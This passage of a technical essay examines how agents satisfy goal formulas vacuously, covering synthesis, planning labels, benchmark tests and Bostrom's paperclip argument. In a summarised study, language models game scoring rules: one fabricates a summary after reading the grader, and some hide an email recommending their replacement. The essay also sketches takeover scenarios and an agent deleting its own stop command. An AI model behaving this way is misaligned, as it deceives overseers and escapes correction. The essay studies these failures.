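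| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| robot's goal | empty | obstacle's goal |
| obstacle's goal; obstacle starts here | empty | robot's goal; robot starts here |

Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and on the right, so the middle column is the only way between the rows. In each round the obstacle moves first and then the robot, each by at most one cell and never into an occupied one. The robot must visit both of its goal cells again and again. If the obstacle could sit in the middle forever, this would be impossible, so the specification assumes that the obstacle also keeps visiting its own two goals:

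(G F obstacle lower left ∧ G F obstacle upper right) → (G F robot upper left ∧ G F robot lower right)

A sensible robot waits for the obstacle to reach the upper right corner, goes up through the middle to its own upper goal, and later waits again for a clear path before coming back. Majumdar and colleagues gave the problem to slugs, a widely used synthesis tool, and got a different strategy. The robot waits until the obstacle has moved to the upper row, then goes to the lower left cell and stays there. The obstacle can never return to that cell, so the assumption is false and the whole formula is true. If the obstacle doesn't move at the start, the robot traps it by staying in the middle.

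Slugs has made no mistake here. The implication treats three of the four combinations of kept and broken promises as equally good. Bloem and colleagues suggest a different ranking for systems whose parts are supposed to work together. Their numbers only illustrate an order of preference:

| In the maze | Assumptions | Guarantees | Value under Ass → Gua | Value if the parts should cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
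| Both keep visiting their goals | kept | kept | 1 | 1 |
| The obstacle stops for good in the upper right; the robot keeps visiting its goals | broken | kept | 1 | 0.75 |
| The obstacle keeps visiting its goals; the robot never moves | kept | broken | 0 | 0.25 |
| The robot parks on the obstacle's goal | broken | broken | 1 | 0 |

The strategy from slugs gets the maximum score in one column and the lowest score in the other. No single formula can express the last column, as with the disk owner's three outcomes.

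Whether the implication is wrong depends on what the environment stands for. If it is an enemy, blocking it may be fine. But engineers often synthesise one component at a time and use the assumptions to describe the rest of their own system, so a component that breaks those assumptions breaks the system it belongs to.

The table also shows a less aggressive fault, in which the controller can stop doing its task once an assumption fails for any reason. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When too many arrive, a controller that only has to satisfy the implication may serve none of them.

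### A partial repair for requests

Many synthesis tools accept only a restricted form of temporal logic called GR(1) (generalized reactivity of rank 1), because synthesis from unrestricted LTL can take doubly exponential time in the length of the formula. GR(1) distinguishes safety conditions from liveness conditions. A finite stretch of a trace can violate a safety condition, such as "never cross the line", but not a liveness condition, such as "eventually reply", because a reply may still come after any length of silence.

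GR(1) tools usually read the implication more strictly than ordinary logic does. The system must keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. Another example from Bloem and colleagues shows what this achieves. A system receives requests and gives grants, and its specification has three parts:

- Assumption 1: requests keep coming, forever.
- Assumption 2: after a request, no new one comes before a grant.
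- Guarantee: a grant follows every request in the next step.

The system can satisfy the plain implication by never granting anything, because this forces the environment to break an assumption. After the first request, the environment breaks assumption 2 if it makes another request and assumption 1 if it doesn't. This fails under the stricter reading because the missing grant breaks a safety guarantee one step after the request, when the environment has broken neither assumption.

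The trick works again if the guarantee is weakened to G(request → F grant), the disk agent's formula, which requires only that a grant eventually follows each request. The stricter reading does not rule the trick out, because there is no particular moment at which the system has violated this guarantee.

### Checking the assumptions

One can also look for assumptions that the system can break. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) studies how to compute the assumptions needed to make a goal achievable, and requires that the environment be able to satisfy them in a way the system can't trivially defeat. Otherwise the system could satisfy the new specification vacuously, by breaking the assumptions.

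*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) builds a test for this into a program that synthesises controllers for robots. It keeps the assumptions, removes the system's other obligations and replaces its liveness guarantee with "false", which nothing can satisfy. If the system can still win from some state that the environment can reach, it must be winning by breaking an assumption. In the maze, the robot can win this altered game by parking on the obstacle's goal. On request, the program also finds a minimal set of assumptions responsible for the problem.

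A warning of this kind shows only that some controller could satisfy the formula without doing the task. Conner and colleagues therefore also check the controller that synthesis produced for dead ends and for cycles from which the robot can never reach its goal. A robot's actions can fail, for example when a closed door blocks its path, so one version of their specifications assumed that repeated attempts would eventually succeed. Some of the resulting controllers satisfied their specification but trapped the robot in such a cycle.

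One paper compared several ways of writing the specification on six tasks, including a river-crossing puzzle and the control of a small quadcopter. Only one way of stating the progress requirement gave usable controllers on all six tasks under both encodings tested. If an inspection of the strategy finds a trap, the program does not turn that strategy into robot code. This check is probably the most practical of the defences because it needs no new theory of synthesis, but it can only reject a bad controller, not supply a good one.

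### Leaving the environment a way to succeed

Majumdar and colleagues change the synthesis to require a non-conflicting strategy, which means that after any finite sequence of moves, the environment must still be able to fulfill its liveness assumptions. The robot may block the obstacle temporarily, but not permanently.

This requirement can't go into the goal formula, because an LTL formula is true or false of one trace, while non-conflictingness depends on what else could have happened. Suppose the obstacle never visits its lower left goal. The robot broke the rule if it was parked there, but not if the way there was always open. The trace doesn't always show which other moves were possible, so Majumdar and colleagues wrote a new algorithm and added it to slugs.

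They tested it on larger mazes. The table gives the number of states in each strategy and the time needed to compute it. For the last column, they let the obstacle move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, so that the robot could no longer break the assumptions.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm | Standard algorithm, obstacle that can't be blocked |
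|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s | 35 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s | 1,119 states, 1 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s | 3,926 states, 37 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s | 4,938 states, 2 s |

In the original mazes, every strategy from the standard algorithm blocked the obstacle. The new algorithm took about ten times as long and produced much larger strategies, but the last column suggests that much of the extra size comes from doing the task, since blocking a doorway is much easier to plan than taking turns through it forever. In the 3 × 20 maze, the standard algorithm's strategy grew from 64 states to 3,926 when it couldn't satisfy the formula without doing the task.

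Non-conflictingness guarantees only that the obstacle has some way to succeed, and the real obstacle may be unable to use it. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that must return to the lower left corner to recharge before continuing to the upper right. Meanwhile, the robot has moved into the middle of the lower row, expecting the obstacle to go straight on. The obstacle still has a free path to its goal in the model, but in practice it is stuck. The method also does not prevent laziness, because the robot has no further obligations if the obstacle breaks down by itself.

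In *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026) try to fix both faults together. Their example is a vacuum cleaning robot that must keep visiting every room, provided that every door keeps opening. The robot can satisfy this formula without visiting the rooms by standing next to a door and blocking it. If one door stays shut for good, it can also ignore all the rooms. Separate repairs for these faults already existed, but the straightforward way of combining them takes time doubly exponential in the number of assumptions and guarantees.

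Their alternative prepares one strategy for every possible set of working doors. Under each strategy, the robot visits as many rooms as it can and never blocks a door. While the robot runs, it estimates from experience which doors still work and chooses among its strategies at random, giving more weight to those that fit the estimates. They prove that the robot eventually settles on the right strategy, which took a few hundred steps in their tests.

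The number of strategies still doubles with every door, so ten doors require 1,024 strategies. The proof also assumes that nobody is working against the robot. Unless the robot blocks a door, its actions must not affect which doors keep opening. The waits between openings must also have an upper limit. A household probably meets these conditions most of the time, but a setting with a competitor might not.

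In 2014, Bloem and colleagues compared ten alternatives to the plain implication. They judged each by whether the resulting system is correct, does its best when assumptions fail, keeps trying when success isn't guaranteed, and cooperates. They found that none of the ten met all four criteria, and suspected that the best choice depends on the application.

### Finding out and making true

So far the agent has avoided its task by keeping the "if" part from becoming true. An agent whose goal is to find out whether a statement is true can fail in a different way, by making the statement true.

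Suppose the thesis owner wants to know whether last night's backup worked, and asks the disk agent to find out whether `copied` is true. A natural formalisation requires the agent to know, at the end, whether a copy exists. The agent can satisfy that goal by making a copy. It then knows that a copy exists and truthfully answers "yes", and the owner goes on trusting a backup system that doesn't work.

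Researchers building the software agent that Etzioni and Weld described ran into this early, because such an agent starts out knowing almost nothing about the computers it uses and spends much of its time looking for things. In 1992 Etzioni and five colleagues published a planning language called UWL, which separates actions that change the world from actions that only observe it. Golden and Weld (1996), in *Representing Sensing Actions*, followed it with a language called SADL. Golden, in *Leap Before You Look*, explains the three labels that SADL attaches to goals:

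- satisfy(P): make P true by any means, and know at the end that it is true. With a variable in place of "true", the goal is to know whether P holds.
- initially(P): know by the end whether P was true when the agent received the goal.
- hands-off(P): don't change whether P is true.

If no copy of the thesis exists at the start, the labels judge the agent's options differently:

| What the agent does | satisfy: know whether `copied` holds | initially: know whether `copied` held at the start | satisfy together with hands-off |
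|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for a copy and finds none | met | met | met |
| Makes a copy without looking | met | not met | not met |
| Looks, finds none, then makes a copy | met | met | not met |

The "initially" label works because no action can change the past. As Golden points out, an action that changes P only makes its original value harder to discover. Once the agent has discovered that value, it may change P freely, so the third row is acceptable under "initially". Hands-off is safer, but it forbids that copy, which the owner might well be grateful for.

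The label also makes it possible to describe an object by a property that the agent is about to change. Golden's example is "find the file currently named paper.tex, and rename it to kr.tex". In an ordinary planning goal, every condition applies to the final state, and none of the obvious attempts works:

| Goal: there is a file f such that … | Result |
|---|---|
| f is named paper.tex and f is named kr.tex | impossible, if a file has only one name |
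| f is named kr.tex | the agent can rename any file, including the thesis |
| initially(f is named paper.tex) and satisfy(f is named kr.tex) | the agent must rename the right file |

Adding hands-off for the file's name would make the third goal impossible as well. The agent can't cheat by first renaming another file to paper.tex, since that file didn't have the name at the start. Golden notes that most planners of the time couldn't express such a goal. An author can also combine "initially" with "satisfy" to require the agent to put things back as they were, a requirement much like Weld and Etzioni's restore constraint.

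The difference between observing and causing also matters inside a plan. Golden's planner can act first and check afterwards. Suppose the goal is to compress the file aips.tex, and the planner does this by compressing everything in the folder /papers. This works only if aips.tex is in that folder. The planner can move the file there beforehand, or it can run the command and then look in the folder to see whether the file had been there. But it must not move the file there after running the command, because the agent would then wrongly conclude that the file is compressed. So a check made afterwards has to be an observation, and the planner makes sure that nothing moves the file between the command and the check.

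Scherl, Lespérance and colleagues argue in *How to Execute a Conditional?* that UWL is often stricter than it needs to be about goals to find something out. Their definition of such a goal, much like "initially", requires the agent to know at the end whether the condition was true at the start. Suppose the agent has to find out whether paper.tex contains the word "theorem", and it knows that a second file contains the word exactly when paper.tex does. Their definition lets the agent delete paper.tex and read the second file, while UWL forbids the deletion.

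They call this "a similar problem (or feature)" to one in ordinary planning, where an agent told to put block A on block B may also glue the two together. They suggest forbidding unnecessary actions, or adding a goal that the contents of paper.tex stay the same. Without such a measure, the "initially" label guarantees a truthful answer about the past, but the agent can still change the object it was asked about.

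Banning all changes doesn't work either, because an agent can answer some questions only by changing something. Scherl and colleagues describe an agent making an omelette from eggs that may be bad. It can tell whether an egg is bad only after breaking it into a bowl. The agent can still do its job if its owner forbids it to change whether an egg is bad, but if the owner forbids it to break eggs, it can never find out which ones are bad.

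### Tests that an idle agent passes

Vacuous satisfaction also occurs in end-state tests for today's software agents. Many customer-service tasks have the form "if the rules allow it, give the customer a refund". When the rules don't allow it, the correct final database is the same as the initial one, so a test that only compares databases will pass an agent that does nothing.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, which tests agents on conversations with simulated customers. An agent could therefore score 38% on these tasks either by understanding the airline's rules or by doing nothing.

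Discarding every task whose test passes before the agent starts is right when the task requires a change, but here it would remove every task that tests whether an agent can refuse. A better test would also check that the agent gave the customer the correct reason for the refusal. Another option is to pair each customer who isn't entitled to a refund with one who is, and give credit only when the agent handles both correctly, so that an idle agent would fail every pair.

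### How often language models exploit a scoring rule

An idle agent passes by accident. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured how often language models do it by their own choices. Specification gaming means meeting a stated objective in a way its authors did not intend. They built eight settings, two of which are an easy and a hard version of the same coding task:

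| Setting | What scores well | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry | a correctly formatted answer for every task, although one task file is empty | inventing an answer for the empty file and not mentioning the problem |
| Sales | reaching a quota that the valid sales can't reach | reaching it with an invalid sale |
| Coding, easy and hard | passing every test, although one test expects a wrong output | submitting code that passes them all |
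| Customer service | high ratings from customers who follow a link | leaving out the link more often for an angry customer than for a friendly one |
| Email assistant | a good opinion of the assistant | hiding an email that recommends replacing it more often than a similar email about a different assistant |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | a wrong answer that the grader is said to prefer | choosing that answer |
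| Multiple choice, action rewarded | a misaligned action that is said to earn a high reward | choosing that action |

The customer-service setting is similar to the hospital example, because "every rating is high" is easier to make true if unhappy customers never get to rate.

All the leading models tested sometimes gamed the rules in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The average rates were highest for the easy coding task, the sales quota and the multiple-choice questions with a revealed score. In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that an article was missing, read the scoring program, and then made up a summary of the article in the required format.

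To test whether training contributes to gaming the rules, the researchers compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the second model was the first after further training with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, combined in one case with another training method. The second model gamed the rules more often in all four pairs, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The pair with the 32% increase is a weaker comparison because its first model had already been trained on the written reasoning of other reasoning models. The smallest increase among the other three pairs was 56%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others, possibly because the training included a lot of coding.

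Some of that increase could come from greater ability. In complicated settings such as data entry, the earlier models sometimes made too little progress to have a chance to cheat. More reasoning during the task had a weaker effect. All six models tested for this gamed the rules more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Each model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming.

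These settings use scoring programs, stated rewards and ratings instead of logical formulas, and the results don't transfer directly. A classical planner always takes the most efficient plan that satisfies its formula. A language model has also learned something about what people want, so it exploits a flaw only some of the time, and how often depends on the model. These tests don't train the model on the score, so the rates measure a tendency it already had.

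The structure of the flawed rules does carry over, and several would be easy to write as formulas. The data-entry rule is roughly "for every task there is an answer in the right format", which doesn't require the answer to be about anything. In the data-entry, sales and coding settings, no honest outcome satisfies the rule, so every outcome it accepts is a false accept, and an agent has to choose between gaming the rule and failing. A planner can also report that there is no plan, but it would never do so here, because some plan does satisfy the rule.

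Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also gave the models a third option by telling them what to do if a task was impossible. In the data-entry setting they could skip the task, and gaming fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. In the coding settings they could give up, which worked less well. Across the settings with impossible tasks, the option greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models, but it had no effect on gaming by the others or slightly increased it.

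Telling the models not to use the particular trick reduced gaming in all of them except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely cheated anyway. The instruction almost eliminated gaming in the sales setting but made little difference in the coding settings. However, whoever writes such an instruction must already know the trick.

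## Deciding whether the goal has been reached

An agent can check its goal formula only against its beliefs about the world, and it stops when it believes the formula is true. If the disk gauge is stuck at 86%, the disk agent stops even though its owner's disk is still 95% full.

### When an agent may drop a goal

The usual theory of how agents handle goals gives them beliefs, desires and intentions, and is known as BDI for short. An intention is something the agent has committed itself to bringing about. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, define how committed an agent is by stating when it may drop a goal. In their logic, φ is a persistent goal of an agent under these conditions:

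- The agent has chosen to pursue futures in which φ becomes true later.
- It believes that φ is false now.
- It will not give up that choice until it believes either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.

The rule for dropping the goal depends only on what the agent believes, so φ itself can be false when the agent stops.

Rao and Georgeff (1991) compare three degrees of commitment in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*. The table applies them to the disk agent, on the assumption that the agent no longer has the goal once the owner withdraws the request.

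| Commitment | Believes the disk is below 90% | Believes it can never get there | Owner withdraws the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | may stop | must continue | must continue |
| Single-minded | may stop | may stop | must continue |
| Open-minded | may stop | may stop | may stop |

A false belief has the same effect as a true one. If the gauge sticks at 86%, all three agents may stop too early, and if it sticks at 95%, they go on deleting files after clearing enough space. An agent that wrongly believes it has no permission to delete anything may give up a task it could easily do, unless its commitment is blind.

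Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has achieved what it intended. To prove that it will actually achieve it, they need the further axiom that whatever the agent believes is true. They admit that real agents often can't satisfy this axiom, since it covers beliefs about the future, and they suggest limiting it to beliefs about the present or about the agent's basic actions.

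The proof of the weaker theorem never uses the fact that the agent acts on its intentions, a weakness that Rao and Georgeff themselves point out. It relies instead on the axiom that an agent eventually gives up every intention. A blindly committed agent gives up an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so it must eventually believe that. Rao and Georgeff also prove a version that does involve action, for a single-minded agent that does only what it intends to do and whose own actions never make it stop believing the goal is within reach. They think it reasonable to expect this of an agent in a world free of surprises.

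### Goals about every file

Suppose the owner asks for a copy of every file in the folder /papers. The agent knows of two files there and has copied both. It has finished only if the folder contains no other files.

Classical planners make the closed world assumption, treating any fact missing from their model as false. Such a planner would announce success after two files. If it instead treated every missing fact as unknown, it could never announce success, because there might always be another file it hadn't found.

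Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, describe a planner called XII that avoids both problems. They built it for the UNIX software agent that Etzioni and Weld had written about. It keeps one database of facts and another that records where its knowledge is complete. An entry LCW(φ) in the second database, short for "local closed world", means that every true instance of φ is already in the first. The UNIX command `ls -a`, for example, lists all the files in a folder. After running it on /papers, the agent stores the files it found and also stores the information that there are no others. When it needs to know whether some statement is true, it proceeds as follows:

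1. If the statement is in the database of facts, use the truth value recorded there.
2. If it isn't, but the agent's knowledge on that point is complete, the statement is false.
3. Otherwise its truth value is unknown.

XII can achieve a goal about "every file" in two ways. Sometimes a single action covers them all. The command `chmod g+r *` makes every file in a folder readable by the owner's group, and the agent doesn't need to know which files are there. If no such action is available, XII runs `ls -a`, replaces the goal with one subgoal for each file, and plans for those.

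The agent's own actions can make its knowledge incomplete. If it knows the length of every file in /papers and then compresses one, it no longer knows them all. The same happens if it moves a new file into the folder. While planning, XII looks for such conflicts and resolves them, for instance by reordering the steps or measuring the new file. Moving a file out of the folder causes no conflict, because the agent still knows the lengths of the files that remain.

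An agent that knows its information is complete also knows when to stop looking. Golden and colleagues describe an agent searching for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for less than $80. The airline can list all its own flights. If none is cheap enough, asking travel agents wastes time, but an agent that doesn't know the list is complete will ask them all, and may contact the same one several times if it appears in several directories. XII therefore never plans an observation to support a goal when it already has complete information about that goal. In their experiments, this substantially improved the software agent's performance.

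Complete information is an awkward goal to give an agent. Golden and colleagues note that deleting all the files in a folder gives the agent complete information about its contents. An agent told only to find out what is in /papers could therefore empty the folder.

XII also assumes that its information is correct and that nothing else changes the world while it plans and acts. If a colleague saves a third file just after the agent runs `ls -a`, the agent copies two files and reports that it has copied them all. The working software agent relaxed this assumption by giving its beliefs expiry times and trying to recover from mistakes. Expiry times make such errors less common, but a colleague can still save a file before a belief expires.

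### What a finite trace can settle

Even an agent with perfect knowledge of the present may not be able to tell whether it has satisfied a formula about the future. At any moment, it has seen only a finite part of the trace. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart defined three possible verdicts on an LTL formula φ after a finite trace u:

- True, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ.
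- False, if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ.
- Inconclusive, if some continuations satisfy φ and others don't.

A program that watches a trace and gives these verdicts is called a monitor. The verdicts it can reach depend on the formula:

| Formula | Can a finite trace confirm it? | Can a finite trace refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| X `below90` | yes, at the second state | yes, at the second state |
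| F `below90` | yes, once use drops below 90% | no, it may still drop later |
| G `thesis` | no, the thesis may still disappear | yes, once the thesis is gone |
| `thesis` U `copied` | yes, if a copy appears in time | only if the thesis disappears before there is a copy |
| G F `below90` | no | no |

The last formula means that disk use drops below 90% again and again, forever. A monitor for this formula can only ever report "inconclusive", because disk use may still drop after any length of time above 90%, and any drop may be the last. The same is true of G(request → F grant), which means that every request is eventually granted. A delayed grant may still come, and an agent that has granted every request so far may ignore the next one.

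A formula is monitorable if, after every finite trace, some finite continuation leads to a verdict of true or false. F `below90` and G `thesis` are monitorable, although each can receive only one of the two verdicts. G F `below90` is not monitorable.

The finite version of LTL avoids inconclusive verdicts by giving every formula a truth value when the trace ends, but somebody has to decide when it ends. If the trace ends when the agent stops working, G `thesis` can be true even though the agent has left a script running that will delete the thesis at midnight.

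### Learning to satisfy a formula

A monitor checks a trace as it happens, but an agent that learns by trial and error has the harder task of finding a policy that will produce good traces. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that the agent can do this with a guarantee only if the formula is finitary, meaning that its truth is always settled within a fixed number of steps H. Of the formulas in the table, only X `below90` is finitary, with H = 2.

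The guarantee here is the standard one in learning theory, called "probably approximately correct". Given two small numbers, ε and δ, the agent must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of trials it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and the same number must be enough for every environment of that size.

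The explanation uses two environments that look the same at first. In both, the agent starts in state g and has two buttons. In one, each press of the left button takes it to state h with probability p, and each press of the right button takes it to state q with probability p; otherwise it stays in g. In the other, the buttons are swapped. The agent can't return to g from h or q during a run, but it can restart while learning. Its goal is F h, "eventually reach h".

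Pressing the correct button over and over satisfies this formula with probability 1, however small p is, and pressing only the wrong one satisfies it with probability 0. But until the agent has seen a press do something, it can only guess which button is correct. The chance that it has seen this within N trials is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Yang and colleagues deduce that the agent needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) trials. If it may fail one time in ten (δ = 0.1), the minimum is:

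| Probability p that a press does something | Minimum number of trials |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 161 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million |

The agent doesn't know p, so no number of trials fixed in advance is sure to be enough. It could keep pressing until something happened, but nobody could say how long that would take.

A time limit removes the difficulty. Suppose the goal is to reach h within 100 presses. If p is one in a million, even the correct button succeeds only about once in 10,000 attempts, so an agent that picks the wrong one does nearly as well as possible. Discounting rewards helps in a similar way, because a reward likely to arrive only after a million steps has almost no value now. With F h, arriving late is as good as arriving early, so an event too rare to show up in training can decide whether the policy is perfect or useless.

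Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on this example and lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply. They describe four ways round the result:

- Use a finitary formula, such as one with a time limit.
- Have the algorithm report how close to optimal it managed to get. In the worst case it reports ε = 1, which guarantees nothing.
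- Supply information about the environment, such as the smallest probability that any transition can have.
- Use operators that resemble those of LTL but have a less demanding meaning.

The theorem concerns algorithmic guarantees that hold in every environment, and an agent may still learn well in a particular one. Supplying a smallest probability is probably realistic for a machine whose failure rates engineers have measured, but much less so for an office computer, where nobody knows the probability of the rarest important event.

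### The agent that never stops checking

Agents that follow Cohen and Levesque's rule can stop too early because of a false belief. An agent that takes its uncertainty into account may have the opposite fault and never stop. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. In *Superintelligence*, he raises the number to a million. The argument is easiest to assess with explicit premises and some invented numbers:

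1. The agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Its utility is 1 if exactly a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise.
2. It can never be certain that it has succeeded, because its senses and memory may be wrong. After making the paperclips, it gives success a probability of 0.999999.
3. It can count the paperclips again. If there are too few, a recount has a 90% chance of revealing this, and the agent can then make the missing ones.
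4. The recount costs nothing, and no other action has a higher expected utility.

The agent's expected utility is 0.999999 if it stops now and 0.999999 + 0.000001 × 0.9 = 0.9999999 if it recounts first, so it recounts. When the recount finds nothing wrong, the probability of a shortfall drops to about one in ten million, and the agent compares its options again.

| Recounts so far, with no fault found | Probability of a shortfall | Gain from one more recount |
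|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 | about 10⁻⁷ | about 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | about 10⁻⁸ | about 9 × 10⁻⁹ |

The gain shrinks each time but never reaches zero, so the agent never has a reason to stop.

These figures assume that the errors in each recount are independent. If staples look like paperclips through the agent's camera, recounting with the same camera will not help, and the agent has to find a different kind of test. This makes the argument more worrying, because new tests may need new equipment, and Bostrom expects the agent to keep acquiring resources for them.

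The recounts also don't have to be perfect. If a recount sometimes wrongly shows a shortfall, the agent can ignore it whenever it judges that making another paperclip is more likely to do harm than good. Bostrom notes that in standard decision theory, information never has negative value.

The word "exactly" affects what the agent does. John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies quotes a passage from the book in which the agent keeps making paperclips in case it has failed to make a million. That is sensible if the goal is at least a million. If the goal is exactly a million, one extra paperclip makes the agent fail, so it has to count. A range, such as 800,000 to 1.5 million, makes it much easier for the agent to be sure it has succeeded. If it aims for the middle, it can miscount by 350,000 and still succeed. But a small probability of failure remains,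 and under these premises that is enough to keep the agent checking.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 1 is false of many agents. A classical planner has no probabilities and stops when its goal test succeeds, and an agent that follows Cohen and Levesque's rule may stop when it believes it has succeeded. Premise 4 is also very demanding, which Bostrom acknowledges when he says that the agent could pursue unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so".

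### Stopping at a threshold

The simplest reply is to let the agent stop once it is, say, 95% sure that it has reached the goal. The program only has to compare a number with 0.95, so it doesn't need to check whether it is really 95% sure, then check that check, and so on without end.

The effect of this comparison depends on where the programmer puts it. If it is a separate command that halts the agent, the agent would still get more utility by continuing, so an agent that can rewrite its own program has a reason to remove the command. If the goal itself is to be 95% sure, the agent can satisfy it by tampering with its own estimate, much as the disk agent could edit its gauge. A better version scores each plan in advance by the probability that it will produce a million paperclips, and treats all plans that score 95% or more as equally good.

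That still leaves open which plan the agent will choose. According to IEET, Bostrom's answer to the threshold is that nothing guarantees the agent will reach 95% in a way that people would find natural. It might have these options:

| Plan | Probability of a million paperclips | Passes the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Run one machine | 0.94 | no |
| Run one machine, then count the paperclips | 0.97 | yes |
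| Seize every factory in the region | 0.9999 | yes |

The last two plans both meet the threshold, so they count as equally good. If the agent prefers plans that take less effort, it will probably run one machine and count. Bostrom's answer therefore shows that a destructive plan can meet the threshold, but not that the agent will pick one. However, avoiding the destructive plan then depends on the agent's preference for less effort, which can also go wrong, as it did when the disk agent deleted the thesis to save a step. The agent could also meet the threshold by building a second agent with no threshold and leaving the job to it. This might take little effort for an agent that can write software.

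### Costs and other goals

The agent will stop recounting if each recount lowers its utility by a small fixed amount, because that amount will eventually exceed the shrinking gain from another recount. If the amount is 10⁻⁸, for example, the first two recounts are worth making but the third is not, since it would gain only about 9 × 10⁻⁹. This reply is stronger than the threshold because stopping now serves the agent's own goal, so the agent has no reason to get around it.

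However, a drawback of checking will deter the agent only if avoiding it is part of the agent's goal. If the agent uses a city's electricity to run its tests, the city has less to use, but the agent doesn't mind unless its utility function includes electricity or people. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, stresses that a drawback for an agent is something that agent doesn't want. He uses this against people who assume that a superintelligent agent would see little drawback in acquiring resources. If such an agent could want anything at all, as Bostrom believes, nobody can know in advance what it would see as a drawback. For the same reason, it isn't safe to assume that an agent will see endless checking as one.

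Gallow also objects to a step in Bostrom's wider argument, the inference that an agent will try to get something because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. He then considers what agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, which is consistent with an agent that keeps checking, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. In his view, such biases at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. However, his method averages over all possible desires, but the paperclip agent has a particular desire that makes further checks worthwhile.

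Competing goals can discourage an agent from rechecking its results, because an agent that spends the afternoon recounting paperclips isn't doing its other work. This is presumably part of why people don't check their achievements forever. But competing goals have this effect only while there is other work to do. An agent whose goals are to make the paperclips, back up the thesis and clear the disk can finish all three, and then it has three results to recheck instead of one.

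### Deadlines

Gallow's example of a harmless goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Gallow points out that an agent with only this goal has no reason to improve its own intelligence or hoard resources first, because that would keep the customer waiting.

This is convincing up to the moment of delivery. "As soon as possible" discourages delay before then, but it doesn't limit what the agent does afterwards. The agent may still be unsure whether the milk arrived, since it could have gone to the wrong house or the agent's memory of the whole trip could be false. If a late delivery is better than none, a check that might lead to a second trip still has some value, so an agent with nothing else to do has a reason to check.

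"Deliver the milk within ten minutes" sets a time limit. After that, the agent has either succeeded or failed and cannot change the result. In the paperclip calculation, a recount raised the expected utility only because the agent could still repair a fault. If the goal is that exactly a million paperclips exist at midnight, a recount at one in the morning leaves the expected utility at 0.999999. In the same paper, Bostrom mentions the general rule that information has no value to an agent if it will never affect any decision. The time limit also makes the formula finitary, as in the two-button example.

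The first of two exceptions is a goal that requires knowledge. For example, Golden's label satisfy(P) requires the agent to know at the end that P is true. If the agent has no deadline for knowing this, a check can still improve the result long after the agent can no longer deliver the milk.

The other is that the agent can be wrong about the time. Bostrom's argument that the agent can never be certain applies to clocks as well as to paperclips. Suppose the agent assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to its clock being fast and midnight not having come yet. A recount then gains about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is tiny but still more than zero. So a deadline doesn't quite defeat the argument if checking carries no penalty, but with even a tiny penalty per check, the agent stops almost immediately.

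A repeating goal, such as making exactly a million paperclips every year, would discourage extreme checking only if people could resist the agent. If they could, taking over a country to recount this year's paperclips might lead them to fight back and stop next year's production, and that risk is surely greater than the chance that a thousandth recount would find a mistake. A single deadline seems safer, because an agent with a repeating goal never finishes and so always has a reason to protect its factory and its own existence.

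None of these replies prevents the agent from taking precautions beforehand. A commenter in the reading group *Superintelligence 12* describes an agent that must make ten paperclips and then shut down, with no penalty for taking its time. It decides that people might interfere, so it takes over the planet, builds a heavily defended factory, and checks the design many times before making the ten paperclips and shutting down. The reading group's notes suggest short time horizons and goals that require few resources. A limit of ten minutes would rule out most such preparations, but a limit of ten years might not.

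## Acting only on a proof that the goal will be reached

An agent can also refuse to take an action until it has proved that the action will make its goal formula true. If φ is the goal formula and a is the statement "the agent takes this action", the agent must first find a proof of a → φ. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked whether such an agent could approve the construction of a similar agent, which could approve a third, and so on, like tiles repeating across a floor.

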